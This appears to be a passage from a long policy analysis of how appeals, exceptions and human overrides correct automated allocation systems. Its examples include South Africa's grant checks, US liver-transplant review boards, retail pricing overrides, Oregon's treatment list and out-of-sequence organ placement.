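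A committee could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 30% of the sample were wrong, about 26 of the 88 untested denials would be errors, and the overall error rate would be about 36%. Reviewing a sample would take far less work than persuading every patient to appeal, and it would include people who were too ill or discouraged to try.

When a patient wins, the insurer pays for the treatment, so no other patient's claim is refused as a direct result. The cost may reach other members through higher premiums or reduced benefits, but it is spread too widely for anyone to notice. The insurer also gains from every wrong denial that no one appeals, so with an appeal rate of 12%, it could lose almost every appeal and still save money by denying too many claims.

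### An appeal that repeats the check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with little or no income. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases to see whether they qualify. Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the software's result as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Both the software and the government's very low income limit contributed to the drop.

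One of the checks looked for bank deposits and could count any deposit as income, so a loan or money received on another person's behalf might disqualify an applicant. The applicant could easily explain such a deposit to a person willing to listen. But appeals were also online-only, and they put applicants through the same verification that had rejected them.

Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court, arguing that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and that 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from one side of the lawsuit, but if they are roughly right, the appeals missed nearly all the errors, as one would expect from running the same check twice. A high rejection rate could also mean that the first decisions were nearly always correct.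 To tell the difference, a court or committee has to know whether the appeal considered evidence that the software lacked.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the regulations were unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It also found the online-only applications and the repeated checks on appeal unlawful. The judge, Leonard Twala, concluded that the government had used these barriers to stay within its budget. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes his finding that the online application had "the result of reducing the uptake" of the grant.

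Each successful appeal left less money for other applicants, because the regulations limited all payments to the amount set aside for the year. Once that ran out, even approved applicants would have received nothing. Like the owners of the ten houses, applicants were competing for shares of a fixed total. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, says the Treasury set the total without estimating how many people would qualify, which left officials to find ways of keeping the numbers down.

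A planning system that doesn't have enough money to pay everyone who qualifies could lower the payment or tighten the income limit, and a committee can debate either change in public. A faulty check combined with an ineffective appeal saves the same money without a vote, and it excludes people whose bank records happen to look wrong.

The government appealed against the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which it said the country could not afford (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the government's kiosks were enough to help them. The court had not ruled by 25 November, and the government was delaying its plans for a permanent basic income until it did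 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

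## Exceptions: how liver review boards correct a formula

An appeal can correct a valuation that used the wrong facts, but it can't help someone whose case the formula handles badly even with the right facts. Suppose the city council values every clinic at 8 points, and one clinic would serve an island with no other medical care. Its sponsors accept that it needs 3 units of labour and 3 of steel, which cost 9 points at the shadow prices. They want an exception, such as a rule that a clinic more than an hour from any hospital counts for 10 points. The software would then accept the island clinic and still value the others at 8. An override would approve the clinic without such a rule, as when officials give a donated organ to someone out of order.

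Each year, American hospitals request thousands of exceptions to the formula that ranks patients for donated livers. The records show how reviewers decided those requests and, to some extent, whether they decided well.

### The MELD score and the patients it misjudges

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for sharing organs, ranks most liver patients by how likely they are to die soon without a transplant. Patients aged 12 or over get a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), and younger children get one called PELD. The original MELD formula uses three blood measurements: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; bilirubin, which builds up when the liver can't clear it; and INR, which rises as blood takes longer to clot. It multiplies the natural logarithms of the three results by 9.57, 3.78 and 11.2, according to *Impact of MELD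 Allocation System on Waiting List*. Doubling a patient's creatinine adds 6.6 points, doubling bilirubin adds 2.6, and doubling INR adds 7.8. OPTN later added blood sodium to the formula.

MELD replaced an older score in February 2002. Dogan and Gurakar (2015) explain in *Liver Transplantation Update* that the older score relied partly on doctors' judgments of symptoms such as ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and that hospitals could manipulate it. MELD's blood tests are harder to exaggerate, but they don't show every danger. Ascites that no longer responds to treatment comes from high pressure in the veins around the liver, and it can threaten patients whose blood tests look fairly good. For patients with liver cancer, the main danger may be that the tumour grows while the liver still works.

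In such cases the hospital can request a different score. Its staff fill in a form with the diagnosis, the evidence and the score they want. If they succeed, they must apply for an extension every 90 days.

### Eleven boards with different standards

Until 2019, each of 11 regions had its own review board, and most had their own criteria. *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates* (Gish, Wong and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2005 finding by Rodriguez-Luna and colleagues that regional approval rates for conditions outside national policy ranged from 28% to 75%.

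Gish and colleagues reviewed 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008, including extensions and appeals. Regions approved between 54.7% and 100% of initial requests. For patients with bleeding, the refusal rate ranged from 8.3% to 75% among the regions that refused anyone. The most common reason for an initial request, at 31%, was ascites or similar fluid around the lungs, so the symptom that had made the old score easy to manipulate was returning through exceptions.

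The researchers followed the patients until 2013. Of those with an approved request, 82.4% received a transplant, compared with 65.7% of the others. Approved patients' chance of a transplant was therefore about 25% higher, and their odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 2.45 times as high. The researchers had no direct data on how ill the patients were, so differences in severity could explain part of this gap and part of the variation between regions.

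Gish and colleagues argue that uneven approval of exceptions across regions helped cause uneven transplant rates. Their figures partly support this, since the three regions that approved the smallest shares of patients also had the three lowest transplant rates. But in the region that approved everyone, 76.8% of these patients received transplants, slightly below the national figure of 77.7%. An exception moves a patient up the queue but doesn't increase the supply of livers, so it probably helps less where every similar patient also has an exception.

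Many exception scores also rose automatically, in what was known as the "MELD elevator". A standard exception often started at 22 points and went up every three months. *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board* (Prentice, 2017) reports that patients without exceptions died on the waiting list more often than those with them, and needed higher scores to get a transplant. The elevator may also have contributed to a decade-long rise in the scores at which patients received livers.

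### How the national board works

OPTN replaced the regional boards with a single national board in May 2019. A request can go through five steps:

1. Software checks the form. If the patient meets the written criteria for a diagnosis and the hospital accepts the standard score, the software approves the request.
2. Any other request goes to one of three specialist panels, for adult liver cancer, other adult diagnoses or children. Five randomly chosen members vote, and approval takes four votes.
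3. If they refuse, the hospital can appeal to the same five members, who can consider any information they found missing.
4. If they refuse again, the hospital can appeal to a team of nine members that holds a weekly conference call, which the hospital's staff can join.
5. The last appeal is to OPTN's liver committee.

The four-vote rule makes approval much harder in borderline cases. If each of the five members is equally likely to vote yes or no, the request has a 19% chance of approval, compared with 50% under a simple majority. This partly protects the other patients in the queue, who have nobody to speak for them. Because members are selected at random, a patient's region no longer determines who judges the request. Two similar patients may still get different answers, because each request goes to a different five members.

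To make the answers more consistent, the liver committee wrote guidance for each panel on common diagnoses. Some commenters objected that regions would lose their ability to deal with local problems. The committee agreed that this might happen and said it was intended.

OPTN also changed how it scores exceptions. The standard exception score for adults is now a fixed number of points below the median score at which patients in the area recently received transplants. If that median is 29 and the policy sets the exception 3 points lower, the patient gets 26. The exception score rises when scores in the area rise, but a transplant at 26 can't raise the median above 29.

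The 2017 proposal also removed an override button, which had let a hospital register a patient at the score it wanted even after a board refused the request. The liver committee reviewed each use of the button after the fact, and only one hospital had used it in over a year.

### The first two years of data

The *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report* (Foutz, 2022) compared two years under the regional boards with two years under the national board.

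| | Regional boards, 2017–2019 | National board, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial requests approved automatically | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Extensions approved automatically | 26.4% | 69.3% |
| All initial requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| All extensions approved | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Average time to a decision | 5.67 days | 4.10 days |
| Share of transplants going to patients with exceptions | 32.8% | 19.1% |

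Much of the increase in automatic extensions followed a September 2020 change that let the software approve any liver cancer extension that met the standard criteria, regardless of the outcome of the patient's earlier requests. Reviewers had previously spent time on cases that a written rule could settle. The automatic share of liver cancer extensions rose from 46% to 90%, and the number that went to reviewers fell from 1,707 to 317, comparing periods of about seven months before and after the change.

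The approval rates in the table include the automatic approvals, so they understate how much stricter reviewers became. Reviewers went from refusing about 8% of the initial requests that reached them to refusing 24%. The software's removal of easy cases seems to explain little of this increase. If it had also approved 32.1% of the initial requests in the earlier period, the regional boards' refusal rate would still have been only about 9%. Strictness also varied by panel. Including extensions, the national board's members approved 88% of adult liver cancer requests, 72% of children's requests and 64% of requests for other adult diagnoses.

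The comparison has two serious problems. It starts in February 2020, when OPTN also began sharing livers by distance from the donor's hospital instead of within fixed local areas, and the pandemic covered about 23 of the following 24 months. Either could have changed who received transplants and who died waiting. They don't as readily explain a threefold rise in refusals, though hospitals may have submitted different kinds of cases.

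After a refusal, some hospitals submitted a new initial request instead of an appeal. The national board approved 56% of these 685 requests. Many probably contained better evidence, but a new request also goes to a new random group of reviewers. For a borderline case with a 19% chance of approval each time, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 34%. A committee that assigns reviewers at random should therefore send repeat requests to the original reviewers, or hospitals with more persistent staff will win more exceptions.

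The national board refused 446 children's requests between July 2021 and July 2024, according to Howell and Schumacher's *National Liver Review Board Enhancements Monitoring* (2025). In roughly the same period, the nine-member team received only 24 children's cases. It approved 12 and refused 6, and the other 6 ended without a decision. As with the insurance denials, a high success rate among so few appeals doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

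Among patients whose initial requests were refused, the rate of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant also rose, from 10.0 to 20.1 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Foutz calls the difference statistically insignificant because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is significant, and a standard test on the underlying counts (18 and 64 patients) gives about a 1% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. A stricter board would probably refuse some sicker patients, and the new rate was close to the 18.4 for patients without exceptions. Even so, the board's overseers had good reason to look at those 64 cases.

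### Were the exceptions accurate?

An exception score is accurate if the patient who holds it faces the same risk as someone whose blood tests produce that score. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* (2023) applied this test to children who joined the waiting list between June 2016 and September 2021. Foutz's figures allow a rougher version of the test for patients of all ages. The table gives the number who died or became too sick for a transplant per 100 years of waiting under the national board.

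| Score | No exception | Liver cancer exception | Other exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–28 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 19.2 |
| 29–32 | 121.4 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| 33–36 | 166.2 | 249.9 | 20.4 |
| 37 or more | 766.8 | 819.5 | 75.5 |

Between scores of 15 and 28, the three groups faced almost the same risk. At 29 to 32, patients without exceptions were six or seven times as likely to die or become too sick for a transplant as those with exceptions. Exceptions at that level seem to have overstated patients' urgency, at the expense of people in much more danger. The high rates for liver cancer in the bottom two rows come from fewer than 12 years of combined waiting time, probably among patients whose blood tests had also become much worse.

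These groups are imprecise because a patient who had an approved exception at any point in the two years counts as an exception patient for the whole wait. But the pattern supports OPTN's decision to set standard scores below the median. Among transplant recipients with exceptions, the median score fell from 28 to 26 for liver cancer and from 30 to 27 for other diagnoses, well within the range where the risks match.

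For children, exceptions partly made up for a fault in the formula. *Accuracy of the Pediatric End-stage Liver Disease Score* (2018) found that PELD ranked children correctly against one another but underestimated their chance of dying within 90 days by as much as 17%. This put them at a disadvantage against adults waiting for the same livers. More than half of child candidates receive exceptions or upgrades to a more urgent status. *Implementation of a Novel Multi‐Center Pediatric Liver Transplant Collaborative Network* (2026) reports that at the partner hospitals of a Pittsburgh children's transplant team, 72% of patients outside the most urgent categories received transplants through written, non-standard exceptions.

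Case-by-case corrections helped only the people who asked for them, as with the ten houses that the tax office overvalued. A child whose hospital wrote a poor request, or none, kept a score that was too low. It was better to change the formula, and OPTN eventually did, noting that nobody had updated PELD since its development in 2000.

### Urgency and benefit

UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), from a Pittsburgh hospital group, summarises an analysis of 4,179 liver cancer requests that the national board reviewed between July 2022 and July 2024. Reviewers approved 84% and refused 15%. The refused patients had slightly more and larger tumours on average, and almost three times as much AFP (44.9 nanograms per millilitre compared with 15.5), a blood protein that many liver cancers produce.

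Scott Biggins, one of the researchers, says this shows that reviewers still handled complicated cases appropriately after OPTN automated the simple ones. It does suggest that they were not approving requests indiscriminately. But Biggins chairs the OPTN committee responsible for the board, and the analysis didn't track what happened to the patients.

The refused patients may also have been in greater danger than the approved ones, because their cancers were more aggressive. Biggins says such cases are "not appropriate for deceased-donor liver transplant", which is a judgment about who should receive a scarce liver. MELD ranks patients only by urgency, so when reviewers refuse an urgent patient because a transplant might not help enough, they are giving weight to expected benefit, which the formula leaves out. They may be right to do so, but a few specialists are deciding, one patient at a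 time, how much expected benefit should count against urgency.

Britain's National Appeals Panel has written rules for this choice. It can grant exceptions to patients who don't meet the national criteria for joining the liver waiting list. An exception lets a patient join the list but gives them no special score. In general, a patient must have a better than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life after a transplant. The patient must also either face more than a 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year without one, or have a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. Each of the seven transplant centres except the one making the request has a vote, and approval takes four votes.

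*The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers all 149 cases from 2011 to 2020. The panel approved 128, including all 10 involving children. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received transplants, and 98% of those survived for one year and 90% for five. The national figures for routine first transplants are about 95% and 83%.

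These are good results, especially since 20 of the 95 adults had already had at least one transplant and 19 were on ventilators. But their median age was 39, and Hakeem and colleagues had no matched group of ordinary patients to compare them with. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved adults who never received a transplant, 10 of whom became too ill while waiting. None of the 19 adults the panel refused received a transplant. The results suggest that the panel rarely approved patients who would do badly, but they can't show how often it refused patients who would have done well.

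### How exceptions become rules

A board that keeps approving the same kind of request has in effect adopted a rule, and everyone saves time if OPTN writes it down. The liver committee usually starts by publishing guidance that reviewers can choose whether to follow. For some diagnoses, OPTN then puts exact criteria into its policy, and the software approves anyone who meets them. By December 2025, nine diagnoses had such criteria, according to UPMC.

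Howell and Schumacher report the effects of two such changes. In October 2021, OPTN updated the standard criteria for portopulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the lungs caused by liver disease, to match newer clinical guidelines. Automatic approvals rose from 83% to 91% of initial requests and from 60% to 95% of extensions. For two diseases that scar the bile ducts, OPTN changed only the guidance, recommending exceptions for patients who had been hospitalized at least twice in the past year with a serious infection. Reviewers then refused 40% of requests, up from 31%, and mentioned the guidance or criteria in 49% of refusals, up from 39%. The new wording evidently influenced some reviewers, though other reasons for refusal also became more common.

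OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposes that guidance recommend a score equal to the median for patients who meet the criteria for either of two more conditions, polycystic liver disease and a form of bile duct damage. In Britain, Hakeem and colleagues suggest that conditions the panel has repeatedly approved, such as some metabolic diseases, might belong in the ordinary listing criteria. Canada still leaves these decisions to its provinces. Four of five provinces in a recent survey gave extra points for repeated bile duct infections, but only Ontario had specific criteria for severe itching, according to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*.

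Rules are applied consistently, so a mistake in one affects everyone it covers. Liver cancer exceptions had written criteria and standard scores long before the national board existed. According to *Fair is fair*, these exceptions contributed to a steady rise in median scores, and the patients who held them did better than other patients in every region. A reviewer who is too generous to one patient may push a few others down the queue, whereas the MELD elevator gave thousands of patients too much priority for years. Nobody could have found the error by reading one request at a time, because each patient received the score the policy prescribed.

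The council would face the same choice after granting exceptions to a dozen remote clinics. It could change the software to count distance from a hospital, which would also help remote districts that had never thought of applying. After that change, no reviewer would look at those clinics individually, so the council would need to audit them as a group to check whether they treated enough patients to justify the extra 2 points.

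## Override: what happens when a committee substitutes its own number

When a liver board grants an exception, the formula still ranks everyone by score. A committee that overrides the formula can replace a value, by declaring something worth more or less than the system assumes, or a quantity, by ordering more or less of something than the system planned. These two kinds of override can have very different consequences, even when the committee has the same goal.

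### Changing a value and changing a quantity

Suppose the city council sees the plan for 40 beds and 20 buses and wants more buses, so it raises the value of a bus from 4 points to 6. The council also chose the original value, but changing it to get a different plan serves the same purpose as an override. The software recalculates the shadow prices of labour (L) and steel (S) by solving 2L + S = 5 and L + 2S = 6. Labour's shadow price falls from 2 to 4/3 and steel's rises from 1 to 7/3, but the best plan is still 40 beds and 20 buses.

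The council has gained no buses, but it has unintentionally changed other decisions. A clinic that needs 3 units of labour and 2 of steel used to break even at 8 points. Its inputs are now valued at 8.67 points, so the software rejects it. The clinic's sponsors would have trouble discovering that the bus vote caused the rejection.

If the council tries again with 11 points, the plan becomes 40 buses and no beds. As with the value of a bed, the plan changes abruptly at a threshold, here 10 points, so no value would reliably produce 30 buses.

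Ordering 30 buses does produce them. They use 60 units of steel, which leaves enough for 20 beds. At the original values, this plan is worth 220 points instead of 280, so the ten extra buses reduce its value by 60 points, or 6 each. The shadow prices would not have shown the council this loss, because at those prices a bus uses 4 points' worth of inputs and is worth 4. But each extra bus takes the steel from two beds, which frees 4 units of labour. The bus needs only one of them, and the other three, worth 2 points each, stand idle.

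| Council's action | Beds | Buses | Price of labour | Price of steel | Cost of the clinic's inputs | Plan's worth at original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 280 |
| Value a bus at 6 | 40 | 20 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 8.67 | 280 |
| Value a bus at 11 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5.5 | 11 | 160 |
| Order 30 buses | 20 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 220 |

The order makes sense only if the council thinks each extra bus is worth at least 10 points, twice as much as a bed, but the council never had to state that judgment. Ordering ten fewer buses would have lost much less value, since 45 beds and 10 buses are worth 265 points, a loss of 1.5 points per bus.

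An order also stays the same when circumstances change. If the city's steel fell to 60 units, the software working from the original values would plan about 47 beds and 7 buses. A standing order for 30 buses would take all the steel and leave no beds, and the council might not notice what it had given up. Setting a value instead lets the plan adjust, but the council can't be sure what it will get.

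In either case, the council needs to see the consequences before it votes. For a plan this small, one more calculation would let the software show the new plan, its cost at the current values, the value the order implies for a bus, and which pending requests would get a different answer.

### Do overrides correct mistakes?

A council may order more buses because it prefers them, and events can't prove a preference wrong. But people often override a system because they think it has made a mistake, and that belief can be tested. Most of the tests come from businesses, where sales and profits show whether the override was right.

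In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override the software's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has few past sales from which to forecast demand for a new part, while a merchant may know something about the cars that will need it. For an old part, the sales records probably contain most of what the merchant knows.

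Sales forecasters override their software much more often. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined over 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. Staff changed an average of 75% of the forecasts. At three of the companies, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest improvement for the effort, since one of the firms held 17 review meetings a month.

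Large changes tended to help, whereas small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so staff usually make one only when they have reliable information. Staff seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A committee could not get the same benefit simply by banning small overrides, because members might then exaggerate their changes to get them through.

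The direction of the adjustments also mattered. More than a third of the increases should have been reductions. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If the three companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. A planning committee would get similar encouragement, because the people who come to its meetings usually want something built.

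When staff at the fourth company, a retailer, raised a forecast, the average error went from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, rather than how much they would sell. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 and still call it a forecast. This kind of override mixes a value judgment with an estimate. If the council wants spare beds in case of an epidemic, it should order spare beds and leave the forecast of patient numbers alone. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the forecast was wrong or the council was being cautious. None of the companies kept an effective record of the reasons for changes.

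### A test on 650,000 products

The forecasting software of 2007 was simple by current standards. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has since tested overrides of a more sophisticated system, which sets a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the fashion market can replace that discount with a larger one. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers.

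The first experiment covered only overrides that would do badly according to the software's predictions of how profit margins would differ between the manager's price and the software's price. Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money, making the baseline profit small.

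The second experiment covered the whole range of products in eight countries for 13 days. Blocking all overrides cut revenue on the affected products by 38% and had no clear effect on profit. But Huelden and colleagues found that blocking did reduce profit for the half of the overrides that the software rated more highly. The managers' judgment was worth having in these cases, which the company could largely identify in advance.

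The managers knew about new fashions before the trends showed up in sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the software could set a different one for each. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, and a two-week experiment can't show whether clearing stock early pays off later in the season. Even so, random assignment makes this much better evidence than comparing products that managers chose to override with products they left alone.

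A planning committee could copy Zalando and have the software rate each proposed override. This is risky because the rating comes from the model the committee is questioning. Suppose a hospital bed takes 3 units of labour but the software assumes 2. The plan for 40 beds and 20 buses would then need 140 units of labour, which the city doesn't have. The best feasible plan is 24 beds and 28 buses, but if the council proposed it, the software would report a loss of 48 points. Zalando could check its ratings against actual profits, and a committee would need comparable evidence before it let the software block overrides.

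Managers also override for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the clothing chain Zara, who could accept or reject the software's price recommendations. Most were more likely to override the recommendations when they had too many to check, according to a summary by the business school IESE. Clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions led the most frequent overriders to follow the software more.

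Overrides can also affect later recommendations. According to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of recent research, a manager who changes a price also changes the sales data the algorithm learns from. If the council orders 30 buses, the software will have data on how many people ride the extra ten, but less evidence about how many patients would have used the 20 missing beds.

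### Overriders with no extra information

Merchants and fashion managers may know things that the software doesn't. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested people who almost certainly had no such extra knowledge. They asked 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a maths test. The participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose to receive an estimate from a statistical model, which used the same nine facts, or from another person. They knew that either estimate would be wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

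Of the participants, 108 had to accept the estimate they received and 184 could change it. The changes made the predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to change an estimate that was badly wrong than one that was nearly right, and when they did change a bad one, they tended to change it by less. Those who could change the estimate were still more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't (48 out of 100 compared with 41).

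The power to override also made the model more popular. Participants chose it over the other person 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and about 73% when they could change it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that participants running competing firms in a game also handed more of their pricing to an algorithm when they could override it. An agency might therefore set up a review committee to make a system easier to accept, whether or not the committee's decisions are good.

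Sele and Chugunova's participants were amateurs who got no feedback on their accuracy. In a later summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova say the results probably depend on how reliable the system is, how much expertise its monitors have, and whether they can examine its inputs.

The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which has plenty of expertise, sets interest rates and publishes economic forecasts. The Fed's staff also prepare forecasts. In 2008 the economists Christina and David Romer compared the two and concluded that the committee's attempts to add information to the staff's forecasts were counterproductive. They suggested that the staff present several policy options with the likely outcome of each, and that the committee choose among them without debating the forecasts. The city council would be doing much the same if it saw the consequences of each plan before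 voting.

Later data weaken the case for that division. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that in more recent years the committee improved on the staff's forecasts, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This resembles the finding about new car parts, since a model has few past crises to learn from. If the Fed had adopted the Romers' suggestion in 2008, it would have discarded the committee's forecasts just as they were becoming useful. Some of the committee's earlier forecasts may also have been deliberately cautious, in which case the committee, like the retailer's staff, would have looked less accurate than it was.

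The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the shortfall appeared mainly in decision-making, while creative tasks showed more promise. Combinations were also more likely to succeed at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone.

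All the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the average describes AI systems that are now several generations old. There are probably fewer tasks at which people outperform newer systems. But dividing the work well can still help, as it did in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, where people judged only the sentences about which the AI had low confidence. The studies of merchants and central bankers suggest that people could also judge the cases with few precedents in the system's data.

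### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1989 Oregon planned to offer public health insurance to everyone below the federal poverty line and to limit the cost by covering fewer treatments. The legislature created an 11-member Health Services Commission to rank treatments by importance. Legislators would then draw a line across the list, and the state would pay for the treatments above it.

The commission first tried a formula that compared the cost of each treatment with the health it produced. Under the resulting list, the state might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. The results were "unsatisfactory", according to the Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*.

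A formula can rank a tooth cap above appendix surgery without an arithmetical mistake, as some invented figures show. Suppose a cap costs $100 and provides a benefit equal to a tenth of a year of healthy life, or $1,000 per healthy year. Appendix surgery costs $24,000 and provides 20 healthy years, or $1,200 per healthy year. If the state spent the $24,000 on caps instead, it would get 24 healthy years rather than 20, so the formula is working as intended. People who move the surgery up the list are giving extra weight to saving someone from death, and the formula doesn't include that weight.

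For its 1991 list, the Oregon Health Services Commission ranked broad categories of care first, then moved individual treatments by hand where the order still seemed plainly wrong. The appendices to its 1991 report cover a telephone survey, public hearings and community meetings. The commissioners therefore had evidence of what residents cared about, which a table of costs and medical outcomes would not contain.

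The federal government still rejected the plan because the ranking depended partly on whether a treatment could restore full quality of life, which put disabled people at a disadvantage. The commission then revised the list. A computer sorted the treatments by their cost and how well they prevented death, and commissioners adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand, or roughly 520 of 696, according to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*. The plan began in February 1994 with enough money for 565 of the 696 treatments.

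So many overrides were a sign that the formula left out something the commissioners cared about. A working group later built much of it into the calculation by giving each category of care a weight and multiplying each treatment's score by its category's weight. This produced an appropriate adjustment in most cases. The version that took effect in 2008 ranked nine categories and put more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). Anyone who disagreed with the ranking could now dispute nine weights instead of hundreds of separate moves.

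It is hard to say whether the commissioners' list was better overall, because no measure comparable to Zalando's profits could settle how much weight rescue should get against other benefits. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, thanked an Oregon House committee for backing a ban on using quality-adjusted life years in the ranking. Quality-adjusted life years count a year in poor health as less than a full year, and the federal government had objected to a similar practice three decades earlier.

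### Organs placed out of order

Oregon's commissioners changed a public list, whereas staff in the American organ system can override the computed order one organ at a time, often in a hurry and without a committee. For each donated organ, OPTN's software produces a ranked list of patients called a match run. A local organ procurement organization then offers the organ to those patients' hospitals in order. OPTN calls skipping ahead on the list allocation out of sequence. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, this generally breaks its policies, and patients lose organs they were matched to.

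There can be a good reason to skip candidates. An organ deteriorates while hospitals consider and refuse it in turn, and a coordinator may know of a surgeon who will take a difficult kidney immediately, which the match run doesn't show. OPTN (2024) defended the practice to federal officials as sometimes necessary to get an organ transplanted at all. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as intended for exceptional cases.

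The share of organs placed out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to a letter to the transplant community by Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives 19% for 2024 and 15.2% for June 2025, taken from a new federal dashboard.

The rise is especially clear for kidneys. Out-of-sequence transplants increased from 342 in 2020 (2% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors) to 2,927 in 2023 (16%), according to *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025), law firm Hooper Lundy's summary of a medical study. HCPLive (2026) reported another study's count of 4,595 in 2024 (22.6%).

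These counts may not be fully comparable, because officials settled on a standard definition only in June 2025. The OPTN/SRTR annual report on kidneys for 2024 left out the figures, which are due in the 2025 edition. Earlier counts may also have missed some cases. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* reports that procurement organizations' coding practices have hidden some out-of-sequence allocations.

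The proportion of kidneys discarded rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023. One might expect a fall if staff skipped patients mainly to save organs. The rise doesn't settle whether that was their main reason, because the proportion might have risen further without the skipping.

Comparing kidneys from the same donor is more informative because the two are usually of similar quality, so quality should rarely explain why staff treated them differently. The study reported by HCPLive looked at pairs in which one kidney went to a patient in order and the other went out of order. Yu, one of the researchers, told HCPLive that the findings cast doubt on whether organ quality was behind these decisions. The recorded reasons for refusal weren't overwhelmingly about the donor or the organ.

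Local practice seems to matter a great deal. The share of livers placed out of sequence ranged from 3.5% to 40.2% among procurement organizations, and 15 of the 57 accounted for half of all cases, according to HCPLive. Some regions may have more hard-to-place organs, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the whole range. Certain hospitals also consistently received out-of-sequence livers over long distances.

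*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* explains that the match run for kidneys balances fairness against making good use of organs. A coordinator who skips down the list changes that balance for one organ. Across thousands of organs, coordinators have changed the policy without a vote. The study that Hooper Lundy summarises found significant socioeconomic disparities in who benefited.

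The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, responded with a dashboard that shows possible overrides by organization and period, with notes on why an organ might have gone out of order, according to its *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. HRSA has since added standard definitions and tools for monitoring compliance, according to its *A Year in Review*. These let an auditor find the organizations that skip most often. To judge whether a particular skip was justified, the auditor would also need to know what the coordinator knew at the time, which a refusal code may not record.

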